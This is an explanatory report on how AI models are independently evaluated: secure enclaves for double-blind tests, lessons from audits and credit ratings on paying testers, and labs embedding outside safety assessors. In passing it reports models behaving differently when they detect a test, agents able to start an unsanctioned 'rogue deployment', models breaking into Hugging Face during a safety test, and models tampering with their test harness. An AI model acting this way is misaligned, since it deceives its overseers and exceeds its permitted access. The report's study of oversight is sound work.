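The model and the prompts were both loaded into a secure enclave, which Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes as a protected slice of a computer's processor and memory. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. The computer's owner can read that memory but sees only scrambled data.

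Encryption alone wouldn't protect the questions, because a program inside the enclave could copy them and send them out. Remote attestation is meant to prove to each party which program is running. As each layer of software loads, the system computes a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the software changes. The chip signs the hashes with a key derived from secrets the manufacturer built into it, and the manufacturer vouches for that key.

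Before sending any data, each party compares the hashes with those of the software it agreed to. If someone has added a line that copies the questions to another server, the hashes won't match and the evaluator can refuse to continue. The evaluator also includes a new random number in its request, so nobody can pass off an old report as a current one.

A matching hash reassures the evaluator only if they know what the approved software does. Ideally, the source code is public, and anyone can build the program from it and get the same hash.

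#### Running the test

Trask and colleagues set out the procedure, which in outline is:

1. Google and the evaluator agree on the test. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it, but gains no special power over it except the ability to switch it off.
2. Each party requests the signed hashes and checks them.
3. If their programs have to fit together closely, the parties can exchange dummy versions of the model and the test to work with.
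4. Google uploads the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator uploads the prompts and its own code.
5. Each party reviews the other's code, and the enclave runs nothing until both approve.
6. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whichever party or parties they chose in advance, and closes.

The code reviewed in step five may contain trade secrets too, so PySyft lets each party black out parts of its code, provided the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list. The list would allow adding two tables of numbers, for example, but not opening a network connection. The evaluator can then approve code it can't fully read, because the hidden parts can't send the questions anywhere.

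| Item | Could Google see it? | Could the evaluator see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes | No |
| Code that runs the model | Yes | Only in part |
| Test prompts | No | Yes |
| Model's answers | No | Yes |

In AVERI's evaluation, the answers left the enclave encrypted, and AVERI decrypted and graded them. It then gave Google a confidential report of written findings and a few figures, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Such a report could reveal something about the questions if it explained why the model failed, but AVERI decided what to include.

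Nobody published a safety score for Gemini, so the public learned that the method could run but not how the model performed. Because the prompts tested safety, the pilot also produced no capability scores like those in a launch table.

The participants didn't publish how much extra computation the pilot needed either. Trask and colleagues put it at less than 5%, but that figure comes from NVIDIA's tests of its chip, not from the pilot. They consider the legal agreements and code review a bigger burden than the computing.

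### The 2024 trial

OpenMined had tried the idea in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the trial used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's secret ones, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's confidential questions. The process took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call. Moving the files and running the test took only 71 seconds, and the participants spent the rest of the time writing the code together and approving it. A real test with lawyers involved would take far longer.

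The 2024 trial had no secrets to protect, and the researcher could see the model's whole design. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* points out that the main advance in 2026 was using real secrets. But the 2024 arrangement was stronger in one respect. Microsoft hosted the enclave, Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the attestation, and neither company owned the model or the questions. In 2026 Google owned the model, provided the cloud computer and ran the service that checked the attestation.

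### How much trust in Google remains?

An enclave protects the user only if the cloud company and the chip maker don't work together against them. That condition is less reassuring when the cloud company also owns the model being tested, and Trask and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. AVERI knowingly accepted that it couldn't inspect or restrict everything that ran, because replacing all of Google's private code with open components would have taken too much engineering. Outsiders also can't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same hash, because each build uses Google's private signing keys.

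Google's announcement says the company "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical report supports a weaker claim, that Google could have seen them only by hiding something in its code or tampering with the attestation. That would have been a deliberate and risky fraud, whereas an ordinary API test can leak through a forgotten log. The pilot therefore protected well against accidental leaks but less well against a determined lab. Hosting the enclave with a company that has no stake in the result would help, but Google's uninspected code would still be a weakness.

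### What an enclave leaves open

Attestation can identify the software in the enclave, but it doesn't show that customers get the same model. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version of a model an ID that reveals nothing else about it. To rule out a false ID, the lab would need to prove which weights its public service was running, as it does for the enclave. An easier check would be to put some non-secret questions to both the enclave model and the public version, then compare the answers. Even then, the product may include filters and standing instructions that weren't part of the test.

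The enclave doesn't check the questions either. A version of FrontierMath with wrong answers would run in it without any problem, and even fewer people could notice the errors.

The pilot was also limited in size, since its model ran on a single NVIDIA H100 chip. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, describe a larger test in which Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight chips. The secure mode slowed the model by 6.7% in ordinary use and by about 33% when the researchers also recorded its internal activity. The account comes from Tinfoil, which supplied the secure computing service. GLM-5.1's weights are public, so the test put no lab's secrets at risk. Still, the test suggests that a large model needn't be much slower in an enclave. Spreading a model across many machines adds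 another risk, because the timing of messages between chips could reveal something about the model's design.

Coding agents would be harder to test this way. In the pilot, the model read a prompt and wrote an answer. An agent also runs commands, installs software and may search the web, and each search could leak part of the question outside the enclave. An evaluator could put the project and all its tools in the enclave and block internet access. That would suit DeepSWE but not FrontierCode, where agents may go online.

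An agent also writes new programs during the test. Nobody can approve these in advance, so the evaluator would have to confine them to a separate sealed area. Trask and colleagues speculate that the enclave would shut down if a model tampered with its harness, because the hashes would no longer match. But they also say the system computes the hashes as the software loads, so it might miss a later change.

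The lab would also have to move its memory features into the enclave. Without them, a sealed test could badly understate the performance customers get, as Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest.

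## What do other industries show about paying the tester?

Even if a sealed computer hides the test questions, someone has to pay the evaluator, and often that is the company whose product is being tested. Factories, bond issuers, car makers and listed companies have all paid to be tested. Their experience suggests that testers can report honestly if the payer can't choose the tester, tie the fee to the result or withhold a result it dislikes. The best evidence comes from a field experiment in India.

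### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required many highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a private firm. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the waste water and boiler smoke. The state could ban auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

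Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. By lottery, 233 of 473 plants joined the new system for two years, and the other 240 stayed in the old one. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
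2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

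Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but repeat checks found that 59% did. About 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the law. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

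In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more pollution where the new rules applied. The change therefore can't be due to more honest firms joining the new system. Higher pay alone is also a poor explanation. The new system paid about 21,000 rupees more per audit, but taking the measurements properly cost about 26,000 more, so an auditor who had previously skipped them would on average have earned more by continuing to skip them.

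The plants responded by cutting average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives as 28%. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. Penalties probably explain this. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% where pollution was over ten times the limit. The size of the average cut is less certain than its direction, because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the average cut to 0.11 standard deviations.

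The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but every plant in the new system started it at the same time. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on each other. For instance, if plants could still choose their auditors, those known for leniency would keep winning business despite the repeat checks.

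Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, and the plant pays a fixed price. National rules from India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) also require random assignment, but they leave fees to later guidelines, and one clause still mentions audits assigned by a project's owner. India may therefore get only part of the system that worked in Gujarat.

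For AI models, repeat checks would be the easiest part to copy. A second evaluator could rerun the tests behind one in five published scores, chosen at random. One Terminal-Bench run cost $5,800, so at that price the checks would add an average of $1,160 per published score. Assigning evaluators at random would be harder, because few can run a demanding agentic test well, whereas Gujarat had dozens of audit firms.

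A model score is also harder to check than a pollution reading. The colleges used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors, so a consistent gap meant the auditors were misreporting. But two honest evaluators can report scores 15 points apart for the same model if they use different harnesses. A repeat check would therefore need the original harness and settings, and it would still catch a false score but not a badly designed benchmark. Gujarat's plants also had to submit an audit to a regulator that could shut them down, whereas labs can usually decline to have a launch score checked.

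### Credit ratings and shopping for the best one

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Since the 1970s, the main agencies have mostly charged the borrower, called the issuer, instead of the investors who rely on the rating.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models how ratings can go wrong when the issuer pays for them. In the model, a bond is equally likely to be good or bad, and only bad bonds can default (fail to repay). The rating agency sets a fee, analyses the bond and shows the issuer the rating. The issuer pays only if it wants the rating published, and since no issuer wants to publish a bad one, the agency earns money only from good ratings.

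A credit rating agency's fear for its reputation limits how much it inflates ratings. If it knowingly gives a bad bond a good rating and the bond defaults, investors stop trusting it and it loses its future profits. It will therefore inflate a rating when the fee is larger than those profits multiplied by the chance of being caught.

Suppose the agency's analysis is right 80% of the time, half of all bad bonds default, and a scandal would cost the agency $5 million. A false rating then has a 40% chance of being exposed (0.8 × 0.5) and an expected cost of $2 million, so lying for a $1 million fee would lose money. In an economic boom, perhaps only 10% of bad bonds default. The chance of exposure falls to 8% and the expected cost to $400,000, so lying for the same fee is profitable.

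Issuers can mislead investors even when every agency is honest, by asking several agencies for ratings and publishing only the good ones, which is called ratings shopping. If an agency is right 80% of the time, it gives a bad bond a good rating 20% of the time. If the issuer can ask two such agencies, and their errors are independent, the bad bond gets at least one good rating 36% of the time.

| What the issuer publishes | Chance that the bond is bad |
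|---|---:|
| A good rating from the only agency | 20% |
| Good ratings from both of two agencies | 6% |
| One good rating, after hiding a bad one from the second agency | 50% |

If an issuer publishes a good rating and hides a bad one, an investor who takes the good rating at face value thinks the risk is 20%, when the two ratings together put it at 50%. This is why Bolton and colleagues find that two honest agencies can serve the market worse than one. Two honest agencies are still better than one that inflates its ratings, and the best outcome in their model comes when every issuer must buy and publish both ratings.

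#### Before and after 2008

The years before the 2008 financial crisis fit the model fairly well. Profits at Moody's, one of the largest agencies, tripled between 2002 and 2006 as banks sold more securities backed by mortgages and other loans. Bolton and colleagues cite Griffin and Tang's study of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of debt sliced up by risk. In that study, 98.6% of the slices rated AAA, the top rating, fell short of the agencies' own stated standard for it. Another study they cite found that mortgage securities from large issuers later lost more value than those from small ones, as would happen if agencies were easier on their best customers. In one sample of subprime mortgage deals, 12 banks and other arrangers accounted for 80% of the business.

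Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. The evidence on ratings shopping is mixed. Two studies found that securities with only one rating were more likely to be downgraded later, but Griffin and Tang found no sign that debt obligations with several ratings defaulted less.

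In June 2008, the three largest credit rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge up front for their initial analysis of mortgage securities. In Bolton and colleagues' model, this removes the agency's reason to inflate a rating, but an issuer can still pay for a bad rating and keep it secret, so Bolton and colleagues also recommend compulsory publication. They recommend outside oversight of the agencies' methods too, because an agency that has already been paid has less reason to do careful work.

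Issuers still pay for most credit ratings, and there are signs that some private ratings are inflated. Only selected investors and regulators see private ratings, which US insurers use to show regulators how risky their investments are. The number of privately rated securities these insurers held rose from 2,850 in 2019 to 8,152 in 2023, according to press coverage reproduced by ESMA, the EU's markets regulator.

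The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the US state regulators' body, looked at 109 securities that its staff had rated and that later got private ratings. The DESK's *Rules & Ratings* reports that the private ratings averaged 2.74 notches (steps on the rating scale) higher than the staff's. The gap was 3.01 notches at small agencies and 1.9 at large ones. Owners who disliked the staff's rating had the most reason to seek another, so these securities are a poor guide to private ratings in general, but the gap is consistent with ratings shopping.

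The NAIC retracted the review after the industry objected, according to The Royal Gazette. Insurance Business' *KBRA disputes findings of Columbia private-credit risk paper* reports that since January 2026 the NAIC has been able to override ratings that differ from its own analysis by more than three notches. The average gap in the retracted review would have been too small to trigger that power.

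A 2026 study from Columbia Business School found that privately rated bonds later had more lasting losses but fewer downgrades than publicly rated bonds in the same official risk category. *Private Credit* (2026), a reply to the study, objects that the study used an outside dataset on rating agencies' staff as a stand-in for the agencies' analytical ability. That criticism may be fair, but it doesn't explain the difference in losses.

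#### Where labs resemble bond issuers

There are few labs, they return with every new model, and they prefer to publish good results. An evaluator that shows a lab its score in private and lets the lab decide whether to publish it has the same weakness as an issuer-paid rating agency. AI buyers have one advantage, because evaluators can score public models without being asked, while agencies very rarely rate a bond unless the issuer requests it. Shopping for a favourable score is therefore a bigger danger in private and pre-release tests.

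Other differences make AI scores harder to police. A bond default is a public event that can expose a bad rating, but nothing similar happens when an AI model's score is five points too high. Customers may be disappointed, but they use the model for different work and can't easily trace the problem to the score. In the theoretical model above, this would make inflated scores less likely to be exposed and therefore more tempting.

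Legal liability is also a weak deterrent. US rating agencies long defended themselves by arguing that ratings were free speech. S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015 to settle government claims about its pre-crisis ratings, but only years after investors had lost their money. A company that chose a model from a free leaderboard would struggle even to show how much a wrong score had cost it.

### Crash tests

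Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars star ratings for safety, published its first results in 1997. Manufacturers complained that the tests were too severe for any car to get the top rating, but a Volvo got it about five months later. Manufacturers now design cars with the tests in mind and advertise their stars, although the law doesn't require a rating.

Governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups support Euro NCAP, but manufacturers can also sponsor tests of their own cars. Sponsorship is less of a problem here than in credit rating because Euro NCAP applies one public set of rules to every car and chooses the individual vehicle it tests, for example by buying it from a dealer. A manufacturer unhappy with its rating also has no other European programme of similar standing to turn to.

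AI evaluators could copy much of this. Some already test models through anonymous accounts, much as Euro NCAP buys cars from dealers. They could also label each result with the year of the rules used, as Euro NCAP does.

The openness of car crash tests doesn't carry over well to AI. A manufacturer that strengthens a car to pass a published crash test usually makes it safer, while a lab that trains a model on published questions may improve little except the score. Designing for the test has limits even with cars. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, began crashing cars closer to the front corner. Only three of the first 11 luxury and near-luxury cars tested earned either of the top two ratings. This small change exposed a weakness that older tests had missed, and evaluators can look for similar weaknesses in AI models by writing new tasks.

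### Financial audit after 2002

Companies listed on the stock market must have their accounts audited, and they pay the auditor themselves. According to Brundage and colleagues, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. An auditor that challenged Enron's accounts would have risked losing both fees. Enron collapsed in 2001, and Andersen collapsed soon after.

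In 2002, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audited. It also created an oversight board that decides who may audit listed companies, inspects their work and can fine them. But the companies still pay their auditors, and Congress did not require them to change auditors regularly, although three former heads of the US markets regulator had supported such a rule.

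The board's inspectors have repeatedly found careless, box-ticking work since then. That doesn't prove the reform failed, because no such board existed before 2002 to look for these faults. But audits still have a weak record of catching deliberate fraud. The German payments company Wirecard, for example, passed audits for years before it collapsed in 2020.

The limit on selling other services would transfer easily to AI. An evaluator could refuse to sell advice or training data to the labs whose models it scores, though some evaluators would have to give up their main business. An outside body could also inspect evaluators by reading a sample of their transcripts and checking their graders. Duflo and colleagues add that auditors who need time to learn a client's books may need assignments of more than a year. An evaluator that has to learn a lab's harness might also need a longer assignment.

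The legal framework for financial auditing is harder to copy. Auditors work to shared accounting standards, and investors may sue them after a company collapses. AI evaluation has no agreed standard for a correct score, so it would be hard to show that an evaluator had been negligent.

### Four ways to pay

No way of paying removes every conflict of interest, but each has a different main weakness.

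| Who pays | Closest example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The lab | Bond issuers and listed companies | The lab can reward leniency with the next contract |
| Subscribers | Credit ratings before the 1970s | Results are easy to copy, and subscribers may want high scores too |
| A pooled fund | Gujarat's experiment | Labs may refuse to join unless someone can compel them |
| Government | NIST's testing programme | Officials may lack money or staff, or give in to industry |

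Having the lab pay is easiest to arrange, because labs have the money and want the results. It is safest when the lab pays a fixed fee in advance and the evaluator will publish whatever it finds. Unless evaluators are assigned at random, the lab can still take its next model to a different one.

Subscribers can have their own reasons to like a high score, though they seem to be better customers because they want to know which model is best. An insurer needs less capital to hold a highly rated bond, so it can gain from a generous rating. In the Columbia study, insurers more affected by a 2021 rule change increased their use of private ratings. Similarly, a company that has built its product on one model may not welcome a lower score for it. Some subscribers may also be labs.

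A pooled fund would not need to be very large. Suppose it paid for ten agentic tests on each of 50 new models a year. At $5,800 a run, the 500 runs would cost $2.9 million, and repeating one in five would bring the total to about $3.5 million. That is less than 4% of Arena's annualised revenue, although staff and new tasks would add a good deal to the cost. Getting labs to take part would be harder than raising the money, because a lab that expected a poor score could stay out of a voluntary scheme. The people running the repeat checks could also grow too close to the evaluators over time, a risk Duflo and colleagues raise about their own two-year experiment.

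Insurers could also pay. Brundage and colleagues consider them natural customers for AI audits, because an insurer that covers the damage loses money if it misjudges the risk. The US crash-test institute shows this can work. But insurers will pay for AI testing only if they cover enough of the losses AI causes. They would also care more about costly failures than about which model writes the best code.

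A government can compel labs to take part, but it may not use that power well. Gujarat's regulator barely reviewed the audits it received under the old system because it thought they were unreliable, and the NAIC withdrew its findings under pressure from the industry. A government might also go easy on labs from its own country. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one payment model, because there is little evidence on the alternatives. Gujarat's current system combines several models. The state requires the audit and sets the price, and the plant pays but has no say in who carries it out.

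## Does outside testing for danger work the same way?

Outside safety assessors usually take less money from labs than commercial scorers do, but they depend more on the labs for access. A scorer can buy access to a model once it goes on sale. An assessor checking whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or might work against its own developer, often needs the lab's permission to test the model before release and read the lab's internal records.

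In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades labs on safety, OpenAI listed its assessors as the UK and US governments' AI institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular. OpenAI gave them early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the candidates for release. METR concentrates on what models can do on their own, and Apollo on whether they secretly work against their developers. SecureBio, a non-profit, tests for biological risks. OpenAI describes this work as open-ended, with each team applying its own methods, so two assessments of one model may have little in common.

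### Looking for a ceiling

A safety assessor wants to know the most a model could do, which is harder to establish than what it did in one benchmark setup. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper limit quickly. If the model had failed all 38, METR could have been 95% confident that it would succeed on fewer than 8% of similar tasks. But Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests, and METR had no harder tasks ready. METR concluded, partly from the trend across earlier models and a little extra information from Anthropic, that the model was probably unable to fully automate research projects lasting several weeks.

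The lab also wants a high score for coding but a low one for danger. A lost connection or a poor harness makes a model look weaker than it is, which hurts the lab in a launch table but helps it in a safety assessment. The model may add to the problem by behaving differently when it detects a test, as Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, described in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in July 2026.

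A clean result is therefore weak evidence of safety. The UK institute has written that its evaluations are "not comprehensive assessments of an AI system's safety". *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* quotes this line to argue that such testing puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, because a lab may carry on until an outsider shows that its model is dangerous. This is a good objection to a system that relies on outside tests alone, but it is weaker where the lab must first argue that its model is safe and the outsider then looks for flaws in that argument.

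### Who pays the assessors?

METR is funded by donations. According to its page *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, it takes no payment for its evaluations but does accept access and free tokens from labs including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The same page lists 15 evaluation reports, 12 of them produced in partnership with the developer. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download their models' weights. METR could test closed models without permission after their launch, as Artificial Analysis does, but by then customers would already have access to a dangerous model.

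Irregular is a private company, so it is closer to the commercial scorers. The government institutes run on public money, so they don't have to please a lab to pay their staff, but they still need access to the labs. In Tech Policy Press' *AI systems are getting more powerful*, a founder of the US effort recalls that its "small, excellent team" had neither the funding nor the access to work inside the labs.

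An assessor that refuses fees can still have ties to the lab. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside, that METR is too small for the job and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at will. METR's openness about its ties counts in its favour, but disclosure alone doesn't answer the objection about access.

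### Four labs open their internal models

METR's biggest exercise so far ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning, which customers don't normally see. They also supplied non-public information, such as how they used the models internally. METR published the resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* in May.

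METR arranged its findings under means, motive and opportunity. It also surveyed 349 researchers, engineers and managers about how they used AI at work. It concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment". METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes such a deployment as a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge.

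Before publishing, METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could approve which non-public evidence went into the public version, but they had no editorial control, according to METR's summary, reproduced in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. A company could therefore keep an embarrassing incident secret, but couldn't make METR drop a conclusion based on it. Readers would then have to take METR's word for that conclusion. METR addressed this with a statement, rare among commercial scores, that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise.

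### Two reviews of one risk report

In an August 2026 report on the risks from its models, Anthropic claimed that misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend, posed a low risk of catastrophe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, a reason that weakens as models improve. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR also judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. It had read the internal version, and examples missing from the public one made it think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public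 evidence suggested.

METR had only that internal report to go on. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes after Anthropic's feedback, none of which altered a conclusion. Anthropic let such a critical review through, which is some evidence that it doesn't use its veto to silence criticism. But outsiders don't see vetoed reviews, so one published example can't establish how often labs veto them.

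METR had better terms for a second review, which covered the section on AI that automates AI research. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, Anthropic supplied extensive non-public data as well as the private report. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but it also thought the models Anthropic had on 15 July might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

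### Days instead of weeks

Most assessors get much less access than METR did in these cases. Some testers told Axios that labs had cut their time with a model before release, in some cases from weeks to days. Labs often give several testers one shared connection with a usage cap, so the testers soon reach the limit.

Suppose an assessor needs ten days with full use of the connection to a model to run 38 tasks. If the lab allows five days and four testers share the connection equally, each gets the equivalent of a day and a quarter, enough for about five tasks. If the model failed all five, the tester could only rule out a success rate above 45% on similar tasks, compared with 8% if it failed all 38. A rushed test can still reveal that a model is dangerous, but finding no danger is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

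Harder tests also cost more. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a tougher cybersecurity benchmark built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Buying information about a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million before any model took the test.

According to Chan, testing windows are short and access is limited because labs let testers in voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said. Unlike a commercial scorer, an assessor of unreleased models may not get another chance to test if it upsets a lab.

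### The promises of September 2026

For a long time the labs treated outside assessment as optional, to be used case by case. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, wrote in August 2025 that outside assessment can add independent methods and expertise the lab lacks. It recommended such assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the choice to the lab. Some caution is fair, since a tester may handle dangerous biological information or trade secrets, but the wording would also let a lab decide that outside assessment wasn't appropriate in awkward cases.

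OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test in July 2026. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), testing the final checkpoint couldn't have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on how a company monitors its models, which an outsider can't learn by sending questions to the finished product.

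In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept to its safety commitments, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge on 12 September. Within days, the heads of xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also backed the idea of embedding outsiders.

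More than a hundred people then signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on what would make such work credible. It asks for:

- evaluators with full editorial control, no significant other business with the lab and no pay that depends on their findings
- several organisations with different expertise, free to disagree in public
- publication of methods, terms and findings after a limited period for redactions
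- protection from lawsuits or lost funding after an unwelcome finding
- the same access as the lab's own senior risk assessors

The heads of Vals AI and Artificial Analysis both signed the letter in a personal capacity. Artificial Analysis offers labs private benchmarking and couldn't meet the first condition if that became a significant business. The letter covers only embedded safety work, but there is no obvious reason selling services to a lab should matter less when the result is a ranking. The Forum reports that METR, SecureBio and Transluce, a non-profit research lab, have started using its AEF-1 standard.

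OpenAI published its own principles on 22 September. It wants outsiders to test its safeguards and examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that it is managing a risk adequately. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) notes that labs would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions. A delay makes sense when publishing a weakness would help an attacker, but it would be hard to justify for a finding that a lab had ignored its own rules.

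### What the labs delivered

Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team, along with company hardware and desks. It also said it would have no veto over their published risk analysis. Both the access and the lack of a veto appear in the headline of the Japanese account by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

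OpenAI's programme is narrower. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, OpenAI names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. The terms differ between them. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the non-profit Transluce, describes six weeks of access to a handful of models, selected internal tests and many transcripts. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and had to approve the staff. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

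Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI only uses internally. Embedding matters most for those models, since outsiders can test released ones without it. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority over the company should see them even if the public doesn't.

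Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer stay, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work. Terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) bar it from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward.

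In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had fired from its safety staff, called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Transluce's own description supports Korbak's main point, though he has a grievance. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but agrees that it falls short of the promise.

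| | Commercial scoring | METR's Frontier Risk Report | METR's October review | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks | The evaluator or the lab | METR, with four willing labs | Anthropic | OpenAI and Transluce, by agreement |
| Access | The model on sale, sometimes earlier | Internal models and non-public information | Anthropic's internal risk report | A few models and selected internal tests |
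| Who pays | Subscribers, investors and labs | METR's donors | METR's donors | No fee; OpenAI covers computing |
| Who may publish | The evaluator, or often only the lab for private work | METR, with labs approving their non-public evidence | METR, unless Anthropic used its veto | Transluce, after redactions and only on released models |

### From access to evidence

Labs have promised to let evaluators see their operations, but Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises a problem that better terms won't solve. Someone still has to make the results useful, and an assessor with a desk, a company laptop and permission to read everything could still lack a good way to tell whether a model is safe.

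Cotra (2026) makes a similar argument about the terms "verifying" and "auditing" in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. AI companies don't yet make standard claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A good result on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to do well on such tests.

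METR saw far more of Anthropic's internal data for its November review than for its October one, but its conclusions in both were best guesses. The extra access gave METR better grounds for its judgement, but it still had to rely on judgement. An accountant with the same access to a company's books could usually check the figures.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that a lab state specific claims, which evaluators then try to confirm or refute. At OpenAI, for instance, Apollo will examine the claim that training didn't encourage models to undermine their developers' controls. Stating specific claims at least lets readers see what the evaluators tested and what would count as failure. Apollo warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on a lab's decisions.

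### Do labs act on what outsiders find?

The best evidence on outside testing for danger comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about leading models.

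The researchers classified 211 findings as adverse, meaning that each concerned an identifiable model or developer and might indicate a credible hazard under the labs' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 also met the study's criteria for significant risk. The researchers then looked for a public response in which the company explicitly credited the outside finding and took a specific, proportionate step, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or limiting access.

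The researchers found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). Governments did little more, with some documented effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings and binding action in only one case.

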